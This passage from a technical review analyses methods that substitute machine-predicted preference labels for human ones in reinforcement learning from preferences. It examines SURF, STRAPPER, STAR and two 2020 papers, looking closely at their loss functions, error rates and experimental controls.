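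The Swimmer results are odd. Agents trained with graded labels scored about 350 points and those with plain labels 300, while PPO trained on the true reward scored only 150. Christiano and colleagues also saw agents with 1,400 labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but only slightly. Because agents are scored on the true reward, the large gap here suggests that the PPO baseline was weak on this task, and so easy for the runs with predicted labels to match.

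Cao, Wong and Lin kept the total at 1,400 labels for those runs and varied how many the estimator supplied. All the runs in this table used grades.

| Teacher labels | Predicted labels | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0 | Above PPO in four tasks, level with it in Hopper |
| 980 | 420 | Highest of all in Walker and Hopper, about the same as with 1,400 teacher labels in Swimmer and Ant, lower in Cheetah |
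| 700 | 700 | About the level of PPO |
| 700 | 0 | Generally below 1,400 teacher labels, above PPO in every task but Hopper |

Reward held up in four of the five tasks when the estimator predicted 30% of the labels, but the advantage over PPO disappeared when it predicted half of them. In the latter case, the estimator both learned from 29% fewer labels and supplied 67% more.

### How wrong the predictions were

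Cao and colleagues measured the estimators by their mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between predicted and actual grade. For each task, they used the regression model with the smaller error. The square root of that error gives a typical error on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Linear regression (standard deviation) | SVR (standard deviation) | Typical error of the better one |
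|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.0514 (0.0752) | 0.0099 (0.0184) | 0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.0688 (0.0383) | 0.0122 (0.0716) | 0.11 |
| Swimmer | 0.0239 (0.0397) | 0.0737 (0.0665) | 0.15 |
| Ant | 0.0356 (0.0846) | 0.0637 (0.1210) | 0.19 |
| Cheetah | 0.0607 (0.0769) | 0.0725 (0.0870) | 0.25 |

SVR did clearly better on Walker and Hopper, and linear regression on the other three. The paper gives one set of errors without separating the 30% runs from the 50% runs.

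A prediction error does the most harm when it moves a grade across 0.5, because the loser is then labelled the winner. In Cheetah, a typical error of 0.25 in the wrong direction would do this to a true grade of 0.65, lowering it to 0.40. A grade of 0.90 would fall to 0.65, which is too weak but still on the right side. In Walker, a typical error lowers 0.65 only to 0.55. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, a true grade of 0.65 would change sides about 27% of the time in Cheetah and about 7% in Walker.

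Because of how Algorithm 1 works, pairs are at risk of being mislabelled when the winner did badly. An error of 0.25 can flip the label of any pair whose winner is in the lower half of the reward scale, while an error of 0.10 can do so only if the winner is in the bottom fifth. So the estimator is least reliable when judging which of two poor segments is better, even when the gap between them is wide.

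The errors also vary widely around their averages. In eight of the ten cases, all but Swimmer with SVR and Hopper with linear regression, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, and for Hopper with SVR it is nearly six times as large. Many small errors and a few very large ones would produce this pattern, though Cao, Wong and Lin don't explain whether the spread is over pairs or over runs.

Cao, Wong and Lin also do not compare the errors with those of a trivial guess. If the segments' rewards were spread evenly, answering 0.5 to every pair would have a typical error of about 0.38, so even the Cheetah estimator would have learned something. If most winners scored low, the trivial guess would do better, and the Cheetah estimator might have little or no advantage.

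Cao, Wong and Lin also had a small advantage that a real user wouldn't have. They apparently chose between the two regression models by comparing their predictions with the teacher's grades for the test pairs, which were the pairs the estimator was meant to save the teacher from labelling. A scripted teacher can grade those pairs without any human effort. With a person, some of the 980 labels would have had to be set aside for this test, leaving fewer to learn from.

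### The missing run with 980 labels

The paper doesn't show what the 420 predicted labels contributed to the 30% result, because it doesn't include an agent trained on only the 980 teacher labels. It compares training on 980 teacher labels plus 420 predicted ones with training on 1,400 teacher labels. This shows that the agents could manage without 420 of the teacher's labels, but not whether the agents needed replacements for them.

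The 50% setting does have a control, because Cao, Wong and Lin had already trained agents on 700 graded labels alone. Those agents beat PPO in every task except Hopper, while the agents with 700 teacher labels and 700 predictions only reached about PPO's level. This evidence suggests that adding the predictions made the agents worse.

The timing of the labels, rather than bad predictions, could explain this result. The run with 700 labels alone could spread them over all of training, whereas the mixed run may have used up its teacher labels early and relied on the estimator to judge later behaviour. That would still count against the estimator, since judging later behaviour was its task.

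If 700 teacher labels were enough to beat PPO in four tasks, 980 on their own should have come closer to the result with 1,400. The predictions may therefore have contributed nothing to the success at 30%. In Walker and Hopper, the mixed runs did better than 1,400 labels from the teacher. The estimator was trained to copy the teacher, so its labels should be no better than the ones they replaced. Regression may have smoothed the grades in a useful way, but chance differences between runs seem at least as likely an explanation.

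The pattern across tasks is some evidence that the predictions affected the results. Walker and Hopper, which had the smallest errors, had the best results at 30%. Swimmer and Ant, with middling errors, stayed level, and only Cheetah, with the largest error, got worse. But five tasks are very few, and Cheetah may have needed more labels for other reasons. The pattern also doesn't show whether the estimator's good labels helped or were merely harmless while its bad ones hurt, since either would produce it. Only the run with 980 labels could distinguish the two.

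### Stated limits and the time saved

Cao and colleagues treat 30% as the upper limit under their current settings. They note that their system draws segments at random, which may affect the labels of pairs that are close to a tie. They suggest choosing segments with more varied rewards or asking for a label when the estimator is uncertain. The second suggestion amounts to deferral. They also think the normalisation in Algorithm 1 needs more study, because the distribution of rewards affects the grades.

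They also noticed problems in the trained agents' behaviour. The Walker agent was very slow to start, despite its high reward, and the Ant agent trained with predicted labels seemed to take longer to learn to walk than the agents trained on plain labels or on the true reward.

The journal version, *Weak Human Preference Supervision for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2021. Its abstract still claims a saving of up to 30%, and also states that less than 0.01% of the agent's interactions need feedback. No replication appears to have been published.

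Giving 420 fewer labels would save a person only 21 to 35 minutes per run, at the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured. The saving would be somewhat larger if choosing a grade takes longer than choosing the better of two options.

Cao and colleagues begin their case for saving labels by claiming that the 2017 method needs at least 5,500 human inputs. That was the number for Atari games. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 700, which is 280 fewer than Cao and colleagues used after their 30% reduction.

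## A classifier that takes over from the human labeller (Zhan, Tao and Cao, 2020)

Cao, Wong and Lin's regression model supplied at most half of the labels in a run, whereas the estimator in *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (Zhan, Tao and Cao, 2020) supplied nearly all of them. (The two Caos are different people.) A person compares some pairs of clips at the start, a small neural network learns from those comparisons, and the network then labels the remaining pairs, with the person adding new labels only once or twice. Zhan and colleagues claim to save 84% of human time compared with the 2017 method and 99.8% overall. More surprisingly, their agents did far better with the network's labels than with labels that came directly from people.

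### One segment at a time

Most of the system follows the 2017 design, with clips of five seconds and a separate reward model that learns from the labels. The new part is a classifier $Y$, which takes a single segment $\tau$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Zhan and colleagues put the segments that won their comparisons in one set and all the others in a second set, then adjust the classifier to maximize

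$$E_{\text{preferred}}\big[\log Y(\tau)\big] + E_{\text{non-preferred}}\big[\log\big(1 - Y(\tau)\big)\big]$$

The first term grows as the outputs for winners approach 1, and the second grows as the outputs for losers approach 0. If the definition is read literally, the second set also includes both segments of every tied pair, so the classifier would learn to treat two equally good segments as losers.

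Zhan, Tao and Cao call the classifier an adversarial network and the method "GAN-assisted", after generative adversarial networks (GANs), but it is an ordinary binary classifier. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell real samples, such as pictures, from fakes made by a generator, while the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The formula above is the discriminator's objective, with winners in place of real samples and losers in place of fakes, but no generator trains against the classifier. The policy is loosely similar to a generator, because it produces the clips and the reward model steers it towards behaviour that the classifier rates highly. However, a GAN's discriminator keeps retraining to reject the generator's latest output, whereas this classifier retrains once or twice and has no rule that the policy's output counts as fake.

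Zhan and colleagues argue that the classifier needs few labels because it is "low-dimensional", with only a binary output, while a reward function is continuous and high-dimensional. This is not very convincing, because the reward model also outputs a single number, both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and the classifier has the larger input, a whole segment instead of one step. The classifier's task may still be easier, because it does not have to identify which steps made a segment good. The reward model still has to learn that from the classifier's labels.

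Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, study classifiers of this kind for language models and interpret their scores in terms of the chance of winning a random comparison. That chance depends on what else is in the comparison. A clumsy but upright walk, for example, beats most of an untrained robot's attempts but few of a trained robot's. A classifier fitted to clips from early in training will keep rating that walk highly until someone retrains it.

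### Two probabilities for one comparison

To label a pair, Zhan and colleagues use $Y(A)$ as the probability that A is preferred and $Y(B)$ as the probability that B is. The classifier scores each segment separately, so the two values need not add up to 1. For example, A could get 0.9 and B 0.6, for a total of 1.5.

The authors' answer is to train the reward model on both numbers at once. With $P$ for the reward model's own prediction that A is preferred, the loss is

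$$L = -\big[Y(A)\log P + (1 - Y(A))\log(1 - P)\big] - \big[Y(B)\log(1 - P) + (1 - Y(B))\log P\big]$$

With outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the first bracket alone gives the lowest loss at $P = 0.9$. The second gives it at $P = 0.4$, where B wins 60% of the time. Collecting the terms settles the conflict, because the whole expression is just twice the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the label

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 + Y(A) - Y(B)}{2}$$

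which here is 0.65. Suppose the reward model has scores of 3 and 1 for the two segments, so that $P$ is 0.88. The slope with respect to A's lead is −0.02 from the first part and +0.48 from the second, or +0.46 in total, and training shrinks the lead. If it fitted this pair alone, it would stop at a lead of 0.62 instead of 2, and the loss would fall from 1.65 to 1.29.

The repair gives a usable label for any pair and prevents cyclic preferences, but it has a side effect when both outputs are high.

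| Y(A) | Y(B) | Sum | Label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 0.545 |

In the last row the classifier gives A odds of 99 to 1 and B odds of 9 to 1, yet the label is close to a tie. Sun and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds as the score, which would turn the same outputs into a 92% preference for A. The difference matters as the agent improves, because if all of its segments come to resemble the early winners, the outputs cluster near 1 and the labels become less and less informative for the reward model. Occasionally retraining the classifier on new comparisons is one way to spread the outputs out again.

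### Four simulated robots

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on four MuJoCo tasks. The human labellers read a description of each task and saw some labelled example clips before they began. The number in each setting's name is the number of initial labels, and more labels followed during training.

| Setting | Later labels | Runs | Swimmer | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
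| True reward | None | 6 | 88 | 3,322 | 1,882 | 8 |
| Scripted teacher, 175 | 175 per 100 episodes | 6 | 140 | 4,063 | 5,514 | 617 |
| Human-175 | 6 per episode | 3 | 107 | 1,462 | 1,158 | −128 |
| Human-345 | 6 per episode | 3 | 140 | 2,758 | 2,712 | 292 |
| GAN-assisted-50 | 50 per 100 episodes | 6 | 167 | 3,961 | 3,485 | 808 |
| GAN-assisted-175 | 175 per 100 episodes | 6 | 131 | 4,124 | 8,238 | 878 |

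The final rewards are averages, and the paper gives no figures for their spread. GAN-assisted-175 beat human-175 in every task and human-345 in all but Swimmer. It also beat the scores the paper lists for the 2017 method (100, 3,900, 5,600 and −100).

In the two GAN-assisted settings, the figures 50 and 175 are numbers of labels that the classifier gave. The paper doesn't directly state how many human labels the classifier learned from, but it estimates the human time at 0.08 to 0.83 hours, at five seconds a query, which would correspond to roughly 60 to 600 labels.

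For Hopper, Zhan and colleagues also checked the classifier on newly generated behaviour. They fine-tuned it at episode 77 (an episode here is 400,000 timesteps) in the 175 setting and at episodes 90 and 182 in the 50 setting. Accuracy stayed high in both, and was higher and steadier with 175. But they measured accuracy against the scripted teacher, so the result shows agreement with the task's built-in reward, not with the people the classifier was supposed to copy.

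### Why did the estimator beat the people it learned from?

On Cheetah, agents scored 8,238 with the classifier's labels and 1,158 with human-175. The gap is odd, because the classifier learned the task from people.

Zhan and colleagues suspect human error, and suggest that 175 starting labels contained too few correct ones to shape the reward while 345 contained enough. If so, a classifier could do better because a few wrong labels among many similar clips have little influence on what it learns. But a reward model fitted directly to the same labels also averages over similar clips, so adding a classifier helps only if it is less affected by errors than the reward model.

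Some evidence suggests that it might. Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs on language-model data, using simulated annotators with error rates of 5% to 38%. The classifiers lost less performance as errors became more common, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. However, those classifiers served directly as reward models and did not label pairs for another model.

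Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier's labels gave better results in Ant and Cheetah than those of the scripted teacher, which makes no mistakes. In Swimmer and Hopper the results were about the same. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because the scripted teacher labelled on the same schedule as GAN-assisted-175 and was also tested over six runs. In Cheetah, replacing people with the scripted teacher raises the score from 1,158 to 5,514. Using the classifier instead adds another 2,724 points, 38% of its total gain over human labels, and these can't come from removing errors. They could come from the graded labels, from luck, or from the two-part loss, which is twice the usual size and so doubles every step of the reward model's training if the learning rate is the same.

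The number of labels, as the paper describes it, doesn't explain the gap either. Six labels per episode is 600 per 100 episodes, more than three times what the classifier supplied. Over 200 episodes, human-175 would need 1,375 labels and GAN-assisted-175 only 525. But at five seconds each, 1,375 labels take 1.9 hours, and the paper reports that a typical experiment with people takes under an hour. In an hour, human-175 could have run for no more than 90 episodes, while at least one GAN-assisted run in Hopper went past 180. If the human runs were that short, their agents may have had less training.

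Extra early labels helped when people gave them. Human-345 differs from human-175 only in having 170 more labels at the start, and it did better in all four tasks, with more than twice the reward in Cheetah. GAN-assisted-50 began with far fewer labels and still beat both. But its classifier had already learned from human comparisons, so its smaller label count doesn't measure how much people contributed.

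Zhan and colleagues changed the policy's objective as well. They add a bonus for the entropy $H$ of the policy, which is high when its choices are varied, so that the reward becomes $r^{ME} = \hat r + \alpha H$. Then they subtract a term for the losing segments:

$$\sum_l \left\{ E_{\text{preferred}}\big[\gamma^l r^{ME}\big] - E_{\text{non-preferred}}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\gamma^l r^{ME})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right] \right\}$$

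Here $\gamma^l$ discounts the reward at step $l$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action under the policy. The update is meant to push the policy towards what people liked and away from what they didn't. However, the learned reward of a stored step does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the entropy bonus would affect the update under the printed gradient. The program presumably did something more than the formula shows.

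Something other than label quality certainly raised the scores. Agents trained on the scripted teacher's labels scored 5,514 on Cheetah, while agents trained on the true reward scored 1,882, a much wider gap than in the 2017 experiments. The new objective may be responsible, or the agents trained on the true reward may have been a weak baseline. Neither would explain why agents trained on the classifier's labels outscored those trained on human labels, unless the human runs used a different objective, which the paper doesn't make clear.

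The source of the fine-tuning labels is also uncertain. For Hopper, the text describes them as human preferences, but the pseudocode allows them to come from either a person or the learned reward. If they came from the learned reward, the classifier would be learning from a reward model that had learned from the classifier, with no new information from people. The GAN-assisted results in Hopper resemble the scripted ones, which could happen if the labels were based on the true reward. However, the paper does not report using such labels, and successful smoothing would produce the same resemblance.

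Human error therefore can't be the full explanation, and more starting labels helped the human runs. The data can't separate the effects of smoothing, schedule and run length, because all three may differ between the human and GAN-assisted settings. Separating them would take a run with the classifier's own human labels, the same policy objective and no machine labels. People's judgements also vary from session to session. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, handles this well in its experiments, which start two algorithms together, mix their clips and have the same person label them without knowing which algorithm a pair came from. Five people each did this separately.

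### Correcting a tired labeller

Zhan and colleagues also claim that the trained classifier can correct wrong labels that a person gives because of fatigue, but they report no experiment on this. A test would need labels from a long session, some of them known to be wrong, and a count of how many wrong labels the classifier corrected and how many right ones it changed to wrong.

Fatigue is a problem for human labellers. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people to compare 36 pairs of clips of a robot arm moving cans. Sessions averaged only 15 minutes, but some participants still became bored and mentally exhausted. In a larger study, 21 people each labelled 115 pairs on a conventional interface, including 10 repeats, and gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody calls a tie, that corresponds to an error rate of about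 12% per answer. Ibarz and colleagues found lower error rates on Atari, but even those did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests its method with 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped and describes these rates as realistic.

A classifier could plausibly correct random slips, and if it learned from the first labels of a session, it would also preserve the judgement of a fresh labeller. It could not correct a habit already present in the labels it learned from, such as ignoring small collisions. A better interface may be a safer remedy. Another 21 people in the study by Lyu and colleagues used an interface that marked important moments in the clips, showed unusual features and gave feedback on consistency. They repeated their answers 89% of the time but took 39% longer. On the same assumptions, that consistency halves the error rate to about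 6%.

Early labels aren't always better, either. Kaufmann and colleagues note that labellers can become more accurate as they get used to a task. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault, because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot knock a can over and then grab it. A classifier trained on his first labels would mark his later ones as mistakes and change them. When the classifier disagrees with a person, we can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the person is tired or has learned something. A rested person would have to look at the disputed pairs again to find out.

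## A reward model that labels its own training pairs (SURF, 2022)

SURF, which Park and colleagues built on PEBBLE in 2022, uses the reward model itself to label new pairs, whereas both systems from 2020 trained a second model to do this. The reward model then trains on the predictions in which it is most confident. These labels are added to the teacher's and don't replace any of the queries the teacher would answer in an ordinary PEBBLE run. SURF therefore saves labelling only when it reaches the same performance as PEBBLE with fewer queries.

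### How a prediction becomes a label

At regular intervals (every 5,000 steps in the robot-arm tasks) the system holds a labelling session. It draws a batch of random pairs and picks a tenth of them for the teacher by the 2017 rule of ensemble disagreement. It also draws a pool of unlabelled pairs, purely at random, from the agent's stored experience. The main text of the paper makes this pool ten times as large as the set of labelled pairs, while the appendix raises it to 100 times for budgets under 1,000 queries. The reward model then goes through a series of small updates:

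1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones.
2. For each unlabelled pair, compute the Bradley-Terry probability that A is better. Label the pair "A is better" if the probability exceeds 0.5 and "B is better" otherwise. Ties do not occur.
3. Drop the pair unless the probability of the favoured segment exceeds a confidence threshold $\tau$. Park and colleagues set it to 0.999 for the tasks Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah-run, and to 0.99 for the rest.
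4. Cut a random piece out of each segment, in the labelled pairs as well as the unlabelled ones, and keep the label.
5. Add the two losses, with a weight $\lambda$ on the machine labels, and adjust the reward model to lower the sum.

In symbols, with $L$ for the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$L^{\text{SSL}} = E\Big[L(A, B, \mu_A) + \lambda \cdot L(A_u, B_u, \hat\mu) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(\max(P_u,\, 1 - P_u) > \tau\big)\Big]$$

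Here $(A, B)$ is a labelled pair, $(A_u, B_u)$ is an unlabelled pair with pseudo-label $\hat\mu$, and $P_u$ is the predicted probability that $A_u$ is better. The last factor is 1 if the prediction clears the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

SURF leaves a pair that fails the test out of the update, whereas a system with deferral would send it to the teacher. SURF recomputes each pseudo-label at every update, so a wrong one can be reversed or dropped if the teacher's later answers change the scores.

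On Window Open, the teacher answered 400 queries at 10 per session, so the last session came after about 200,000 steps. Because SURF draws its unlabelled pairs at these sessions, its reward model apparently stops labelling when the teacher does. Zhan and colleagues intended their classifier to keep labelling without the person, a role that SURF's reward model doesn't have.

### What a label at 99% confidence can teach

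A threshold on probability is also a threshold on the gap between the two summed scores, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a probability of $P$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

| Predicted probability | Gap in summed scores | Average gap per step, over 60 steps | Slope of the loss for the pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
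| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.12 | −0.001 |

These gaps are not hard to reach, because SURF limits each step's score to between −1 and 1, so the totals for two 60-step segments can differ by as much as 120, far more than 4.6. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, fewer than one accepted label in 100 would be wrong. But a network fitted to 100 comparisons can assign a high probability to a wrong label, and that label would still pass the threshold.

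The last column shows that a high threshold admits only pairs that change the model little. A pair the model predicts at 0.99 has a slope of −0.01, while a teacher's label on a pair predicted at 0.5 gives a slope of magnitude 0.5, fifty times as large. Taking four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one doesn't change this, because the loss averages over the unlabelled pairs instead of summing them. A lower threshold would admit pairs with larger slopes, but more of their labels would be wrong.

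The reward model's own labels can still help, partly because the teacher's labels also have less effect as training proceeds. Once training has fitted a labelled pair to 0.99, its slope is also −0.01, so an unlabelled pair counts for about as much. There are also far more unlabelled pairs. On Window Open, according to the appendix, each session added 1,000 of them and only 10 labelled pairs. In addition, SURF uses the optimisation algorithm Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the slopes, so a small slope need not mean a small step. The entropy minimisation that Park and colleagues credit thus amounts to widening the gaps between kinds of behaviour that the reward model could already tell apart.

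SURF also crops its training segments. It starts with pairs of 60-step segments, picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts a piece of that length from each segment. The two pieces have the same length because the formula compares sums of predicted rewards, but they can start at different points. Park and colleagues reason that a person would probably give the same answer for slightly shifted or shortened clips.

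Suppose that A leads B by 4.8 over the full 60 steps, for a probability of 0.992, and that 3 points of this lead come from the first ten steps. If both crops leave out those steps, the lead falls to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86. The label is still "A is better", so the slope of the loss is −0.14, about 17 times as steep as for the full pair. A label that had almost no effect on training now has a larger one, and because the reward model has to account for A's win using the other 50 steps, it relies less on any single moment.

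### Nine simulated tasks

Park and colleagues used a scripted teacher in all their experiments. They tested six tasks from Meta-world, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk). The budgets were 400 to 10,000 queries for the arm tasks and 100 or 1,000 for the locomotion tasks. The paper describes both locomotion budgets as a few minutes of human time, but 1,000 queries would take 80 minutes at 750 labels an hour.

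With equal numbers of queries, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all nine tasks, averaged over five runs each. On four of the six arm tasks, it matched SAC trained on the true reward. One of these was Window Open, where SURF matched SAC with 400 queries and PEBBLE was far behind. The introduction gives success rates of about 100% for SURF and 50% for PEBBLE on a task with a few hundred queries, evidently this one. In the PEBBLE paper, PEBBLE took 2,500 queries to come close to SAC on Window Open, and Park and colleagues conclude that SURF needs about a sixth as many.

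That ratio could overstate the saving. The figure of 2,500 comes from a different set of experiments, and Park and colleagues show no PEBBLE run on this task with a budget between 400 and 2,500. PEBBLE might have succeeded with 1,000.

On Walker-walk, SURF improved on PEBBLE at budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. Pseudo-labels are most attractive when human labels are this scarce, but that is also when the reward model's confidence has the least basis.

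SURF also worked when the agent received images instead of joint angles and positions. With 200 queries, it roughly matched an agent trained on the true reward in Walker-walk. For images, Park and colleagues used only one unlabelled pair per labelled pair and, except in Cheetah-run, cut the weight of the pseudo-labels to 0.1 and cropped less. They don't explain these changes, but they suggest that the original settings gave pseudo-labels too much weight for images.

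### Separating the pseudo-labels from the cropping

On Walker-walk with 100 queries, Park and colleagues compared plain PEBBLE with versions that added pseudo-labels, cropping, or both. All four versions used the same number of teacher labels and the same rule for choosing them. Cao, Wong and Lin did not run the equivalent test, which would have been their method with 980 teacher labels and no predictions.

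Pseudo-labels alone made learning faster and raised the final performance significantly. Cropping improved the results both with and without them, and the combination did best. The pattern was similar on Window Open with 400 queries and on Hammer, another arm task, with 10,000. This is better evidence for machine labels than either of the 2020 papers offers, and cropping can't explain all of the improvement because the run with pseudo-labels alone had no crops. However, the evidence consists of learning curves on three tasks. The 2,100 queries saved on Window Open also can't be credited to machine labels alone, because that run also used cropping, which reuses the teacher's labels.

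The other tests, all on Walker-walk with 100 queries, varied the settings. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, while 0.95 did worse. Image classifiers trained in this way often use 0.95, but Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between two answers needs a stricter threshold. A random guess is right half the time with two answers, compared with one time in ten with ten kinds of image. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair instead of four lowered performance slightly, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to its own labels. The weight $\lambda$ mattered more than either of these settings, and Park and colleagues expect that tuning it would have improved performance further.

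Cropping was also robust to the range of crop lengths. Versions that let the length vary by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps either way all beat PEBBLE without cropping, though 20 did slightly worse than 10. Multiplying all the numbers in a segment by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 also helped, but less than cropping. Adding random noise made the agent worse.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs passed the threshold or how many of the accepted labels were right, though the scripted teacher could easily have checked every pseudo-label. The drop at 0.95 fits the view that wrong labels cause the damage, but without those counts that remains a guess.

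### Similar clips that deserve opposite labels

Cropping relies on the assumption that a small change to a segment does not change the preference. In *STRAPPER*, Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption often fails. In one of their examples, people prefer a car that drives straight to one that weaves about. If the first car drives just as well but fails to avoid a pedestrian at one step, everyone prefers the second car. The two versions of the first car's drive are nearly identical, but they should receive opposite labels when compared with the second car's. They call this the similarity trap.

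It causes two problems. First, any method that trains a model to give altered copies of a segment the same label will sometimes enforce a wrong label. Second, when a partly trained model compares the safe drive with the fatal one, it tends to predict a near-tie, and another model trained on that prediction learns to overlook the fatal step. SURF avoids the second problem because a near-tie never passes the threshold, but it also learns nothing about the fatal step from such a pair.

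The risk with SURF's crops depends on when the decisive moment occurs. The shortest crop has 45 steps, so every crop includes the middle 30 steps of a segment. An event at the last step is much more likely to be cut. A 50-step crop has 11 possible starting points, and only one of them includes the last step. If a robot drops an object at that step, ten of those 11 crops omit the drop but keep the label that was based on it.

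Kang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. A teacher model (a learned one, not the scripted teacher) labels the unlabelled pairs with probabilities, and a student model trains on these together with the original labels. The student then becomes the next teacher. The new part is a term called peer regularisation, which takes the prediction for one random pair and the label of another random pair, and subtracts the loss between them:

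$$L^{\text{peer}} = E\big[\ell(P(x), y)\big] - E\big[\ell(P(x_1), y_2)\big]$$

The label $y_2$ belongs to another pair, so it is unrelated to $x_1$, and the subtraction penalises the student when its prediction for $x_1$ matches $y_2$.

For a pair with label $y$, the first term has slope $P - y$. If the segments appear in random order, the labels of other pairs average 0.5, so the second term subtracts $P - 0.5$. The remaining slope, $0.5 - y$, does not depend on the prediction. A pair labelled "A is better" therefore has a slope of −0.5 whether the student gives A a 50% chance or a 99% chance, and training keeps widening the gap. Even a cautious label of 0.6 has a slope of −0.1 and pushes the student towards certainty. This agrees with a theorem, cited by Kang and colleagues, that the ideal solution gives one of the two segments a probability of zero.

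The experiments only partly support the argument. Kang and colleagues first added four kinds of semi-supervised learning to PEBBLE, with a scripted teacher and three runs per task. All four helped on two locomotion tasks, including plain pseudo-labels like SURF's, which gives Park and colleagues some independent support. The three methods that enforce consistency between altered copies matched or beat pseudo-labels on the locomotion tasks but did poorly on two arm tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the similarity trap, because handling objects requires precision.

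However, those methods scaled the numbers in the segments by at most half a percent. If positions are in metres, a coordinate of one metre moves by at most five millimetres, which is small for a task that counts an object as in place within a few centimetres. Such a slight change seems unlikely to reverse the right label often. The scripted teacher also adds up rewards, so a single step can outweigh all the others only if the task's reward includes a penalty that large. Kang and colleagues don't show that these tasks have one. The problem may well be real for people, who can reject a clip because of one moment, but the results on the simulated arm are weak evidence for it.

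On four arm tasks, STRAPPER performed about as well as SURF or better. On locomotion, peer regularisation lowered performance, which Kang and colleagues attribute to less exploration. The paper's claim that STRAPPER "consistently outperforms" earlier methods therefore holds at most for the arm tasks. On Walker-walk with deliberately faulty teachers, STRAPPER was more robust than PEBBLE and three other semi-supervised methods as the errors increased. The constant slope of the peer-regularised loss may explain this. Under the plain loss, a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a much larger gradient than the correct labels around it. With peer regularisation, right and wrong labels produce gradients of equal size, so the majority of labels determines the direction of the update.

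### SURF as a baseline in later work

Later papers have reported less favourable results for SURF. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PEBBLE, STAR's own method, and MRN, which adds a second level of optimisation to improve the agent's value estimates. The experiments used a scripted teacher on three locomotion and three arm tasks, with five runs each. The scores below are shares of SAC's score with the true reward.

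| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

SURF came last in both groups, below the method it extends. STAR, which uses no pseudo-labels, scored more than twice as high as SURF on average.

The arm score of 1.000 does not mean perfect success. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues report success rates for STAR of 65% on Window Open and 81% on Sweep Into. If SAC had succeeded every time, the average could be at most 0.82, even with 100% on the third task. The scale therefore makes all four methods look more successful than they were, but doesn't change their order.

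Smaller query budgets may partly explain why SURF did so much worse than in 2022. Window Open and Button Press had only 100 queries each, while SURF's smallest budget for the robot arm in 2022 was 400. But Walker-walk had 200 queries, and Park and colleagues had found a clear gain with that number. The settings may also have mattered. Bai and colleagues used SURF's public code and gave all methods the same networks and shared settings, but they don't list SURF's threshold, loss weight or crop lengths. The original thresholds differed between tasks, so if they used a single threshold for all six, that could have hurt SURF's performance.

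The other possibility is that pseudo-labelling makes an existing weakness worse. Bai and colleagues point out that the plain cross-entropy loss is never satisfied. It rewards an ever larger gap between winner and loser, so a reward model with few labels becomes overconfident. Their remedy changes the target for a win from 1 to 0.95, and training then aims for a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

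and no more. For a pair at 0.99 with the label "A is better", the slope in STAR is 0.99 − 0.95 = +0.04, so training narrows the gap. In SURF it is −0.01, and in STRAPPER about −0.5, so both widen it. A reward model that fitted STAR's targets exactly would have no training pair confident enough for SURF's threshold.

STAR worked best with stronger smoothing on tasks with few labels and weaker smoothing on tasks with many. This suggests that overconfidence is worst where labels are scarcest, but Park and colleagues reported SURF's largest gains there too. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing how many pseudo-labels were correct in each set of experiments.

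Most of STAR's advantage doesn't come from the reward model, though. Its second component works on the agent's value estimates, which are predictions of the total future reward that an action will bring. STAR makes a cautious estimate from stored actions only and keeps the policy close to what that estimate supports. Removing this component hurt more than removing the smoothing in all three tasks where Bai and colleagues tried both:

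| Task | Full STAR | Without smoothing | Without the cautious estimate | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success) | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

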